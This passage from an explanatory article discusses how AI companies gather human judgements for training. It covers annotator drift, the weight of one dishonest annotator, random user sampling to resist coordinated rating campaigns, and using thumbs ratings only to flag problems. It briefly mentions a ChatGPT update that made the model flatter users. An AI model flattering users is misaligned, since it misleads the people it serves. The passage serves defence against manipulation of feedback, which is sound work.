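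Annotators' judgements go out of date too. Nie and colleagues found that reward models at Meta correctly predicted annotators' choices in later batches of fixed conversations only about 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on a batch rose to between 72% and 74% once they added it to the training data. A company that relies on annotators has to keep paying them, and each one has more influence than an ordinary user. If 20 annotators share the work equally, one dishonest annotator supplies 5% of the judgements.

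Companies have other sources of judgement. Programs can check mathematics and code, written principles can settle some disputes in advance, and expert testers can notice problems that ratings miss, as some did before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. A company can also ask randomly chosen users to compare two answers. If 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users belonged to a campaign, a random sample of a million would include about 11 of them. People who answer such requests may differ from those who ignore them, but campaigners cannot choose to be asked. X's newest defence for Community Notes uses the same principle.

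Thumbs ratings could then be used only to find problems. If thumbs-downs rose on one subject, staff would read the conversations and ask annotators or a random sample of users to judge the answers. A campaign could get the company's attention, but the ratings alone would not change the model. It could still take up staff time that would otherwise go to the problems of users who never rate answers.
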